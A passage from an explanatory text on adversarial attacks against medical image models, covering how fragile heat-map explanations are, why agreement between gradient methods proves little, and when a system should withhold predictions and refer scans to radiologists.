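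Repeating the calculation is more useful for heat maps. Myana and colleagues found that random noise alone changes them a lot, so computing the map for a few noisy copies of the input can give a reasonable idea of how fragile it is. A doctor could then be shown only the regions that stay highlighted in most of the maps, much as Anani and colleagues leave out pixels without a guarantee.

Comparing explanation methods can help too. Dombrowski and colleagues cite evidence that combining several methods often makes explanations harder to manipulate. But methods that share gradients can fail together. When Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs to change the plain gradient map, integrated gradients also changed, and more than SmoothGrad did. Agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients is therefore poor evidence that a map is sound. Disagreement can also be harmless,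 since the gradient and Shapley values differ in the lung example without any attack.

### Declining to predict

When a check fails, the system can withhold its prediction and pass the case to a person. Low confidence is not a good enough trigger because attacks often produce confident wrong answers. Disagreement among predictions on noisy copies of the input, or a warning from a detector, is more informative, though both can miss an attack.

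How much this disrupts care depends on how often the system stops unaltered scans. If attacks are rare, most of the scans it stops will be false alarms, as with the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of unaltered scans, a large hospital could ask its radiologists to read the flagged scans, but a clinic that uses the model because it has no radiologist would have to send those patients elsewhere or leave them without a diagnosis.
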